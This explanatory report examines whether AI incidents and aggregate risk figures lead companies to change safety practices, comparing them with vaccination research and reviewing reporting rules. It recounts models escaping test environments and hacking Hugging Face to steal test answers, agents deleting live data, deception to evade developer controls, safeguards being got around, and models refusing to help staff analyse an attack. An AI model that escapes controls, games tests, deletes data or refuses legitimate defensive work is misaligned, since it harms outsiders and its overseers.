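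This is only weak evidence that aggregate risk figures have no effect. After an incident, customers and journalists ask what a company will change, which gives it a reason to answer, but they rarely ask when a report on aggregate risk comes out. A company that gradually strengthens its testing after reading several such reports might never announce it, and its managers might not remember which report persuaded them.

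Statistics can also affect a company indirectly, as when regulators use accident statistics to write railway rules. If a regulator or an insurer did the same for AI agents, a developer would probably cite the new rule or the insurer's demand as its reason for changing a practice, rather than the underlying statistic.

Researchers would probably need internal records from before a decision, such as minutes of a meeting where managers discussed a new figure, to find an effect of statistics. Public statements explain decisions companies have already made, and a recent incident is an explanation customers can understand more easily than a small change in an estimated probability.

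### What the AI Incident Database records

A larger collection of cases may not solve these problems. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, along with 4,743 related reports. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports they consider official public responses from whoever built or used the system. Only 48 incidents, or 5%, had a report with this tag.

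However, when Richards and colleagues read all 163 tagged reports, they found that only five met the editors' own definition of an official response. Some of the others quoted companies' replies to questions from journalists or regulators, which often blamed a supplier or a user. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers.

The figures for different kinds of incident show how misleading the tag can be. In about 45% of all incidents, the same organisation had developed and deployed the system, so it was clear who should respond. These made up 33% of the incidents with tagged responses. In another 9.4% of all incidents, nobody knew who had developed or deployed the system, but these made up 29% of the incidents with tagged responses. Converting these shares into approximate numbers gives:

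| Who was responsible | Incidents | With a tagged response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known organisation | 433 | 16 | 4% |
| Nobody identified | 90 | 14 | 15% |

Incidents with no identified company were therefore about four times as likely to have a tagged "response". Most of them involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. In one case, pupils at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates. Parents organised meetings, the police investigated and lawmakers promised new legislation, but none of these responses shows whether an AI developer changed its practices.

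The genuine responses reveal little about this either. They include Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist and sexist messages within a day of its launch, and Google's statement about historically inaccurate images from its chatbot Gemini. Richards and colleagues found that the companies said they intended to learn and improve, but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently. OpenAI's account of the sycophancy incident was unusually detailed.

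One of the more specific changes in the database came from a deployer, the Detroit police, who announced new safeguards for their use of facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. As is often true in the company cases, it is hard to separate the effect of the incidents from that of the legal pressure that followed.

### Why none of this gives a response rate

The editors can tag a company's response only if a news report describes it, so a company that changed a lot without announcing it looks the same in the database as one that did nothing. The 5% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often companies respond to incidents.

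The incidents are also an unusual sample. A few people submitted many of the reports, and almost all the reports come from English-language media, which favour surprising or controversial events. Companies might respond more often to such events than to failures nobody writes about, or less often if many of the events are embarrassing but easy to dismiss.

The number of incidents depends on how editors count them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Dutch scandal in which the authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused families of benefit fraud. Editors could record this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. It is also not clear when the harm began or ended, and without a start date nobody can calculate how long a response took.

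Repeated failures cause a similar problem. The database contained 41 Tesla crashes in the group of incidents where a large technology company had both developed and deployed the system and users were harmed. If all 41 had the same cause and a single software update fixed it, their response rate would be 100% when editors treated the crashes as one problem, but only about 2% when they linked the update to a single crash.

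The cases of OpenAI, Replit and Waymo have the opposite weakness, because they are well known partly because of how the companies responded. Suppose AI agents delete data at 100 companies, and ten of these incidents become famous. Nine of those ten companies announce a new safety practice, as do 18 of the other 90. Someone who studied only the famous cases would conclude that 90% of companies respond, when the true figure is 27%.

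## Where the comparison with vaccination fails

Because public records can't show how often AI companies respond to incidents, it is tempting to fill the gap with what researchers have learned about vaccination. That inference rests on six premises:

1. A case nearby is a sign of danger to me.
2. Small cases come before large ones.
3. Whoever takes the precaution avoids the loss.
4. Protection is one act that reliably works.
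5. The more others protect themselves, the less reason I have to.
6. Someone counts the cases, so published figures are a fair guide to the danger.

Each of the six premises fails for some companies or some kinds of harm. If all six held for AI, we could expect developers and deployers to respond to incidents and statistics much as parents do, with results like those in the epidemic models.

### 1. A case nearby is a sign of danger to me

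Whooping cough passes between people who meet, so a child is in more danger when a classmate has it. AI failures rarely pass from one company to another. When two companies' agents delete live data, the companies more likely use the same model, rely on the same supplier or face the same method of attack. A relevant failure may therefore occur at a company in another country and another line of business. Contaminated food is a closer comparison than infection, because one illness is a warning to everyone who bought from the same batch, wherever they live.

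Suppose that any AI model has a 10% chance of containing a certain fault, and that each deployer of a faulty model has a 50% chance of suffering a failure in a given year. Every deployer then has a 5% chance of a failure, but the pattern depends on whether ten deployers use ten separate models or share one:

| | Ten separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures in a year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
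| Chance that at least one deployer has a failure | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that five or more do | about 1 in 16,000 | about 6% |
| One deployer's chance of a failure, if another has had one | 5% | 50% |

A deployer learns nothing about its own risk from a failure elsewhere if the models are separate, but if the model is shared, the failure means that the deployer's risk is ten times higher than it thought. A year without failures is also more informative with a shared model. If none of the ten deployers has a failure, the chance that the model has the fault drops from 10% to about 0.01%. A deployer with its own model sees only its own record, so a year without a failure lowers that chance only to about 5%.

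Researchers call heavy reliance on one system "algorithmic monoculture", after the practice of planting a single crop. Work by Bommasani and colleagues, described in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), supports the idea that systems built from shared components tend to exclude the same people. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that several agents built on one model can fail at the same time on the same inputs. Using a second agent to check the first may therefore give less protection than it seems to if both use the same model.

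Real deployers fall somewhere between the two columns of the table, because separate models are not fully independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, running on 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program. The versions shared many failures. Developers also train small models to imitate larger ones, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that the small models can inherit the larger ones' weaknesses. It is hard to measure how closely two models are related in this sense. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that a claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent ones.

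A failure at one AI developer can inform another even when they don't share a model. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, the news prompted Anthropic to search its records, and the company found three similar incidents involving its own models. This is one of the clearest known examples of an AI developer acting on another developer's incident, although a one-off search isn't a safety practice.

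Sharing a model can also make problems easier to fix. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which is mainly about hiring, argues that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose, and points out that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when every outcome comes from one algorithm. In the example above, a developer could protect all ten deployers by repairing one model. But relying on one model can also cause wide disruption. In June 2026, Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models. The US government then imposed temporary export controls, and Anthropic had to disable two models for everyone, including its own staff.

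A nearby incident is therefore a sign of danger in AI too, as long as we measure nearness by what companies have in common rather than by location. A company may find this nearness hard to judge if it doesn't know which models its suppliers use.

### 2. Small cases come before large ones

An epidemic that infects thousands begins with a few cases of the same disease. AI agents delete data often enough for companies to learn from each other's losses, but a first catastrophe might come without smaller accidents before it, or after ones that looked unrelated. A company that waited for a nearby incident would then act too late. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether smaller accidents, which they call "warning shots", will come first and lead to enough action.

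*Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives a pessimistic account of what a warning shot needs to work. The event must be vivid, sudden and unexpected, and happen early enough for people to react. It must also lead people to blame AI and oppose further AI development, and someone must have a workable policy ready. A pandemic that began with the help of AI would be vivid, but investigators might never establish that AI was involved, and governments might respond by using more AI to prepare for the next one. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet the essay argues that society has done surprisingly little to protect itself against another pandemic.

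These conditions are strict because the essay is about what would lead governments to restrain AI development enough to prevent human extinction. A company could restrict its agents' access to live data after an accident that met very few of the conditions.

Recent events give the pessimists some support. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several incidents that drew little response from US policymakers in the nine months before the Hugging Face case. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had automated 80% to 90% of the work in several successful attacks. Over the following three months, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment and posted on public web pages.

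The essay suggests that the Hugging Face case received more attention partly because the AI companies stressed its importance. Anthropic had described the April escape deep in a 244-page document. If the essay is right, whether an incident counts as a warning depends partly on who describes it and how. Similarly, Oster found that parents responded more to whooping cough in counties that notify the media.

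A disaster may also be a warning only to people who already have some idea of its significance, as *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues. A comment on the essay adds that small accidents can make people complacent when nothing terrible follows. This fits the experiments on near misses.

Other writers are more hopeful about the effect of incidents. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that a concrete incident can open discussion of rules that previously seemed politically impossible. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, written after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had behaved aggressively towards users, describes two public sceptics who began to take the dangers of AI more seriously. It also warns that opinion could split along party lines, as it did over climate change in the United States.

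*Warning shots* argues that politicians will act once they understand that AI threatens their own lives, even if they haven't seen a disaster. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. But the first governments to understand the danger responded by building the weapons, which makes the comparison less reassuring. One commenter objected that most people change their beliefs after something visceral, not after an abstract prediction.

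The Hugging Face incident quickly drew attention, but people did not agree on how to respond. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but did not endorse the bill, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. At a Senate hearing in September, senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* suggested that the chance of an AI safety law before the November election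 might be remote.

A single incident may also matter less than a series. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face case might not prompt regulation on its own, but that it came soon after another alarming development and added to a visible trend. Policymakers who respond to such a trend are reacting partly to individual cases and partly to something like a statistic.

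*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists which warning shots lead to effective change as an open research question. Most of the debate about warning shots concerns governments and the public, so it provides little direct evidence about companies. Companies can probably learn from small cases of recurring harms such as lost data, but to prevent a first catastrophe they would have to act on test results or expert estimates, as some already do for biological weapons.

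### 3. Whoever takes the precaution avoids the loss

Vaccination only partly fits the premise that whoever makes the decision bears the consequences. Parents decide for their children, and some of the benefit goes to people whom the child would otherwise have infected. AI fits the premise much less well, because the harm often falls on outsiders. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder gained access to some of its internal datasets and several credentials.

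Suppose that an accident would do $100 million of harm, that the company responsible would bear $10 million of it, and that a $1 million precaution would prevent it. The precaution is worthwhile for the company only if it thinks the accident is more than 10% likely, whereas it is worthwhile for society at any probability above 1%. If a nearby incident or a published figure raises the company's estimate from 2% to 6%, the company still has no financial reason to act. A researcher might wrongly conclude that its managers had ignored the information.

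The gap between a company's loss and the total harm is widest for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it has. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that standard models of risky investment limit a company's loss to what it invested. The harm from artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work), could be far larger.

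Companies do bear some of the consequences of harming outsiders, mainly by losing customers. The security researcher Jake Williams asked Kahn and Forlini why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again if the Hugging Face attack came from a failure of its own controls. But a company can also benefit from the publicity an incident brings. A commentary in Lawfare argues that OpenAI used the crisis to publicise the power of its models, though the commentary makes clear that OpenAI didn't stage the attack.

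Legal liability could bring AI closer to the premise. Liu reports that a nonprofit sued OpenAI in September 2026, though it asked the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, rather than to award damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, suggested that developers should pay when their systems cause damage.

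For now, the premise fits deployers better than AI developers. PocketOS lost its own data, so it had an obvious interest in preventing a repeat, though its customers also suffered.

### 4. Protection is one act that reliably works

Unlike a parent choosing a vaccine, a company has to choose among many safety practices and maintain them, often without much evidence that they work. A change it makes after an incident may address only the failure that caused it.

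Suppose an AI system has 20 unrelated faults, each with a 1% chance of causing a serious failure in a given year. The chance of at least one serious failure is about 18%. Repairing the fault behind the latest incident reduces this to about 17%. Restricting the system's access enough to halve the risk from every fault reduces it to less than 10%. A company could therefore respond to every incident and still be almost as exposed as before.

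Engineers in older industries can often find the exact cause of a failure. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of Apollo 1, which caught fire and killed its crew. NASA found the cause, and six of the seven Apollo spacecraft it later sent to land on the moon did so. The page contrasts this with AI systems that behave in ways nobody predicted. Waymo's repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes suggests that a company can also identify the situation in which its system fails and still not fix the problem.

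Some safety practices create problems of their own. Testing models for dangerous abilities is a safety practice, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Safeguards meant to stop attackers then hindered Hugging Face's response. Leading US models refused to help its staff analyse the attack because their requests looked too much like preparations for one. The staff turned to a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own servers.

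Testing before release also does little about the models that companies use internally. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued in an article that the Hugging Face case exposed this gap; CSET's *Helen Toner* (2026) summarises the article.

Even after a safety measure takes effect, its results can be hard to judge. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined deepfake incidents. Their measure of risk fell sharply after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, but not after broader measures such as the EU's AI Act. They think this is because a platform can control what it hosts, while broad rules don't reach anonymous users. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall in 2020.

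Still, the contrast with vaccination isn't absolute. Whooping cough vaccination takes several doses and its protection fades. Some AI precautions are simple and dependable, which makes them much more like a vaccine than retraining is. An agent without access to a live database can't delete it, whatever fault the model has. Sridhar Iyer, who works on AI at the security company Versa, told Kahn and Forlini that controls should sit outside the model for this reason.

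### 5. The more others protect themselves, the less reason I have to

Herd immunity encourages free-riding. Suppose that vaccination costs a person 1 point and the disease costs 10, and that someone unvaccinated has a 5% chance of infection if their neighbour is vaccinated and a 20% chance if not. The person's average results are:

| | Neighbour vaccinates | Neighbour does not |
|---|---|---|
| Person vaccinates | −1 | −1 |
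| Person does not | −0.5 | −2 |

The person does best by making the opposite choice to the neighbour.

AI developers who compete with each other can face the reverse. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled companies racing to win a large prize. Unsafe development is faster, but it may lead to a setback that wipes out the company's gains. Two companies that move at the same speed share the prize, and otherwise the faster one takes it all. If the prize is close and large enough to outweigh everything the companies earn along the way, a company's payoff is roughly its share of the prize, multiplied by its speed and by its chance of avoiding a setback. Suppose that unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and carries a 70% chance of a setback:

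| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 0.50 | 0 |
| Company is unsafe | 0.45 | 0.225 |

Here the company does best by making the same choice as its rival. If the rival is safe, being safe is slightly better than being unsafe, but if the rival is unsafe, a safe company loses the race. If both companies are unsafe, each gets less than half of what it would if both were safe, but neither gains by slowing down alone. The model may understate the benefit of caution, because it gives the safe company nothing even if its unsafe rival has a setback.

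The result depends on the chance of a setback, p, and the speed of unsafe development, s. When p is greater than 1 − 1/s, or 33% in this example, everyone does better if all companies are safe. But companies in the model tend to copy whichever approach is more successful. Against rivals who are equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe company wins a quarter of the prize on average and an unsafe one wins three quarters. Safe development therefore spreads only when p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, a range Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, companies end up unsafe even though they would all be better off safe.

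Below 33%, unsafe development is better for everyone in the model. But welfare here means the competitors' average payoff, so this conclusion may not hold if accidents mostly hurt outsiders. When the prize is a long way off, steady earnings matter more and safe companies do better.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a similar game in pairs. Each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more and moved the player 1.5 steps instead of one, but they raised the chance that a winner would lose everything. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

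Players chose Unsafe about equally often when the maximum was 60% and when it was 90%, but they responded more to their rivals. When two players were level and one had just played Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. The round's payoffs can't explain the copying, because Unsafe earned 1.4 points more than Safe whatever the rival did.

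In theory, the difference in risk should have mattered. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models play the same game, the most successful strategy is to play Unsafe throughout when the risk is 10%, to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival when it is 60%, and to start with Safe and then copy the rival when it is 90%.

The experiment is relevant because players responded to what they saw a rival do, but not clearly to a change in a stated probability. However, they saw a rival's choice rather than an accident, so this isn't evidence about nearby incidents. The effect of rivals' choices also comes from an exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support the original hypotheses. The game also left out harm to outsiders.

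Market structure may also matter. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that racing benefits nobody, including the likely winner, and that each side can influence whether the other races. If so, the tendency to match a rival could also favour safety, because one developer's credible caution would make caution easier for the next.

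Free-riding can still occur in AI, though. Ten deployers of the same model would each prefer that another test it and report the fault, because the developer's repair would protect them all. The free-riding premise therefore fits deployers that share a model, but the reverse may be true among AI developers in a close race.

### 6. Someone counts the cases

Health agencies can estimate prevalence because they know roughly how many people there are, but public AI incident databases rarely have a comparable denominator. If reported incidents double while use of AI triples, the risk per use has fallen by a third, but someone who saw only the count would think the risk had doubled.

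Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where such counts can be checked, because companies that test them in California must report every collision. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly numbers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers also used each source to sort months into stages, such as a rapid expansion of incidents. The two sources agreed on 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Allowing for delays in news reporting did not remove the mismatch.

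This comparison may make the database look worse than it is. The database collects newsworthy incidents from many places, while the state's reports cover all collisions on its roads, so the two series were unlikely to match closely. But people who see only the database's totals can't tell whether self-driving cars are becoming more dangerous.

Researchers need a substitute for usage figures when nobody publishes them. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight popular software tools. After they adjusted for bookmarks and media attention, the risk appeared to rise in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. Bookmarks are a poor measure of how many people make deepfakes, so the date is uncertain.

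Many incidents never reach a database. Anthropic's three cases were in its own records, but it found them only after another company's incident prompted it to look. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. The paper also finds that AI, unlike established high-risk industries, has no widely used system for recording near misses.

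Events at different companies can also be recorded as one incident or several. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) covers escapes by models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in a single entry.

Individual incidents aren't necessarily a better guide than published counts, since the ones companies hear about are an unusual selection too. AI developers can also calculate much better rates for their own products, because they can see how much people use them. But a company that gives little weight to a published count of AI incidents may be reasoning well, while a parent who ignores a carefully measured prevalence has less excuse. Even if both react mainly to nearby cases, their reasons may differ.

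### Where the comparison works best

The evidence on vaccination probably applies best to deployers of the same product who face the same recurring fault. Suppose 100 small businesses use the same coding agent, which occasionally deletes live data. A deletion at one of them is a warning to the other 99. The losses are frequent and small enough to learn from, and the business that gave the agent access bears much of the harm. Each business can remove that access in an afternoon without falling behind competitors. If the agent's developer publishes how many tasks it completes, the businesses can also compare deletions with total use.

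Even then, a business that removes its agent's access to live data makes no other business safer, whereas a vaccinated person helps protect other people. The developer would have to repair the agent to protect the whole group.

A company can suspend or recall a product only if it still controls it. Uber could suspend its tests after the fatal crash in 2018 because it ran its own fleet. Abraham and colleagues contrast this with deepfake software, which people had copied thousands of times before any authority tried to control it. No company could recall those copies, even if it understood the danger.

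## What the vaccination findings suggest for reporting AI incidents and risks

A business can guard against a fault in its AI agent only if it hears what happened to others that use the same agent, just as a parent needs to hear about an outbreak to respond to it. The vaccination research suggests several ways to design such warnings. No known research has tested these designs on AI developers or deployers, so they are inferences, and some depend more than others on AI resembling an infectious disease.

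### Warning people after the first few cases

In Oster's data, parents' response per case was about ten times larger in small outbreaks than in the largest ones. If deployers react similarly, the first few incidents change their behaviour the most, so issuing warnings only after a serious accident would miss the best opportunity to influence them.

Speed also matters because the same failure can harm more businesses before a warning goes out. Suppose a faulty update causes an agent to delete live data at two businesses a day. A warning after two days comes too late for four businesses, and one after 15 days comes too late for 30.

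This suggestion applies well to deployers that share a model, but much less well to companies whose systems have little in common. Whoever sends the warning should therefore choose recipients by what they share, such as a model, a supplier or the same kind of access, rather than by location.

A low threshold would also include near misses. A notice should describe these as disasters that almost happened, so that readers don't become less careful.

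### Sending the precaution with the warning

Searches for whooping cough returned to normal within a month or two of an outbreak. If managers' interest in an incident fades as quickly, a notice recommending a new approval process may achieve nothing, because they will have moved on before the process is ready. If the notice instead links to a setting that blocks deletions, managers could turn it on the same afternoon.

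Restricting an agent's access is also more likely to keep working after people lose interest than an approval rule, which works only if people keep reading the requests. An AI developer can avoid the problem altogether by making the change for every customer, as Replit did when it separated development databases from live ones.

Schaller and colleagues found that outbreaks also raised vaccination against other diseases when infants could get the vaccines at the same appointment. Someone who is already in an agent's settings to block deletions might also be willing to turn on separate backups, so the notice could offer both.

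The comparison with vaccines is weakest on effectiveness, because AI developers may adopt a precaution that doesn't work. Waymo's first fixes for school buses and closed freeway lanes did not solve the problems, and a hurried fix for an AI agent could give customers false confidence. A notice should include whether anyone has tested the precaution. If a recommendation has to be made quickly, restricting access is safer than retraining.

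### Who should send it

Outbreaks had larger effects on vaccination in the four states where a state or regional office coordinated the response. This finding supports having one body alert everyone affected. It is the weakest of the findings used here, though, because those states differ from the others in many ways.

A regulator usually doesn't know which businesses use a particular agent, but the company that sells the agent does, so that company is the natural one to warn them about a fault in it. A central body would be more useful when a weakness affects several developers' products, such as when the same attack works on many models. If people can download a model and run it themselves, nobody has a complete list of users, and a public notice may be the only option.

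### Naming the weakness as well as the fault

In Oster's data, whooping cough outbreaks did not raise vaccination against other diseases, and a company may respond to an AI incident in the same narrow way. An incident notice could reduce this risk by describing both the fault ("this version deletes a database when a password doesn't match") and the general weakness ("the agent could delete live data without anyone's approval"), since only the second description is useful to a business with a different agent.

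Companies may generalise from an incident even if the report doesn't describe the weakness behind it, as workplaces seem to have done after OSHA's press releases. But describing the weakness takes one more sentence, so it is probably worth doing even if the benefit is small.

Incident databases would need to group their records by weakness as well as by AI system. Paeth and colleagues define "incident variants" as events with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known incident. This category works well for repeats of one fault, but it would separate two incidents in which agents from different companies deleted data because they lacked the same safeguard.

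### Turning a national count into a local figure

Statistics can also be local. An AI developer that knows how many tasks its agent completes, and how many go wrong, can send each customer the failure rate for the product they use.

Suppose that a country records 1,200 deletions of live data by AI agents in a year, and that two million businesses use such agents. A manager who divides the first number by the second gets a risk of about 1 in 1,700. With better data, the manager could make the figure more relevant:

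| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count only tasks in which an agent could reach live data | 1,200 deletions in 60 million tasks | 20 per million tasks |
| Count only the agent this business uses | 480 deletions in 12 million tasks | 40 per million tasks |
| Multiply by the business's own use | 2,500 tasks a year | 0.1 deletions a year |

An average of 0.1 deletions a year means about a 10% chance of at least one in any given year. If a deletion costs $50,000, the expected loss is about $5,000 a year, compared with the $30 the manager first calculated. A precaution that costs $1,000 a year now looks worthwhile, although the national count hasn't changed.

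More local figures are based on fewer cases. If the agent were new, the rate of 40 per million might come from four deletions in 100,000 tasks. The true rate could then plausibly be between 11 and 102 per million, which would make this business's risk 3% to 23%. Missing reports also make the rate too low. If customers report only one deletion in four, a reported rate of 40 per million means a true rate of 160, and the risk is about 33%.

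There is little evidence that local figures change behaviour. The district figures in Sardar's trial did not lead people to report more precautions, though most were already careful. The experiments on rare events are more encouraging, and suggest that a local rate might be most useful to a business that has never had a failure.

### What the current rules require

One of the EU AI Act's two sets of reporting rules, Article 73, covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (DLA Piper, 2025, quoting the Act). According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, companies have 15 days to report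 an incident, 10 if it may have caused a death, and two for widespread violations or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this as an early warning system, but the warnings go to national regulators, not to other companies. Article 73 will also probably apply to few systems for some time, because the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

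The EU did not postpone the rules for the largest general-purpose models, according to National Law Review. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for these models report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on severity. Companies must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also look for serious incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, which could alert them to incidents at other companies.

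Under California's SB 53, companies that develop the most powerful models, which the law calls frontier developers, have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records act, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. Officials may share them with other parts of government, but the law does not require anyone to tell other AI developers or deployers.

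Instead, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. California will collect accounts of particular incidents and turn them into aggregate risk figures. The law doesn't require the report to include how much people used the models, and anonymising it may prevent deployers from recognising their own models. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

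The Paris Call comes closest to a promise to warn peers. Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), supports rapid alerts and timely sharing of information about serious incidents, including between AI companies. It also covers early signs of serious harm, which could include near misses. But it sets no deadlines, and the signatories agreed only that it is worth exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. Google, Meta, the United States and China are not listed as signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement is too weak.

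The AI Incident Database is voluntary. Anyone can read it, and its editors accept near misses, but they rely on public reports, and nobody has to submit one by a particular date.

| Scheme | Who receives the report | How soon | Do peers learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | National regulators | 2 to 15 days | No duty to tell them |
| EU, largest general-purpose models | AI Office | 2 to 15 days | No duty to tell them |
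| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | At most through anonymised yearly information |
| Paris Call | Governments and AI companies, in principle | No deadline | Intended, but no agreed mechanism |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone who looks | No deadline | Yes, if they check |

A two-day deadline would be quick enough to help other businesses if the warning reached them, but most of these reports go no further than a government office, and many incidents don't have to be reported at all. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53, all of which involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has led to harm. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes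 another, in which a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deletion of PocketOS's database would almost certainly not have counted as any of these.

The law also didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called this a mistake. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the attack. Its own incident may have changed OpenAI's position, but supporting a stricter law isn't a safety practice, and the company may have expected California to tighten the law anyway.

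The position in Europe is less clear. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their safety practices in response. Their answers could reveal changes that the companies never announced.

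OpenAI also disclosed the attack publicly, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. A confidential report to a regulator would not have had this effect unless the regulator had passed it on.

### False alarms and too many warnings

A lower threshold means more warnings about problems that turn out not to matter. Suppose checking a warning costs a business $100 in staff time, and a real fault would cost $10,000 if nobody checked. If one warning in 20 is about a real fault in the business's own system, each check prevents $500 in losses on average and is well worth making. If only one in 200 is, each check prevents $50 in losses on average, and the business would do better to ignore the warnings.

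Evidence from Hurricane Bertha suggests that false alarms don't always make people ignore later warnings. But that was one false alarm, whereas a business might receive hundreds of AI warnings a year. In Wu and colleagues' survey, some software developers often approved agents' actions without close review. Constant requests for approval may have worn them down, though the survey didn't test this.

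Sending warnings only to the people they concern would reduce both problems. If 200 AI products each generate three warnings a year, a business would get 600 warnings if it received them all, but only 15 if it received just those for the five products it uses.

### Why companies may not report

An AI developer that reports an incident risks losing customers or being sued. It may also look worse than a rival that keeps quiet, especially if people compare counts of incidents without allowing for what share of its incidents each company reports. A low threshold for reporting makes these problems worse for developers that report honestly.

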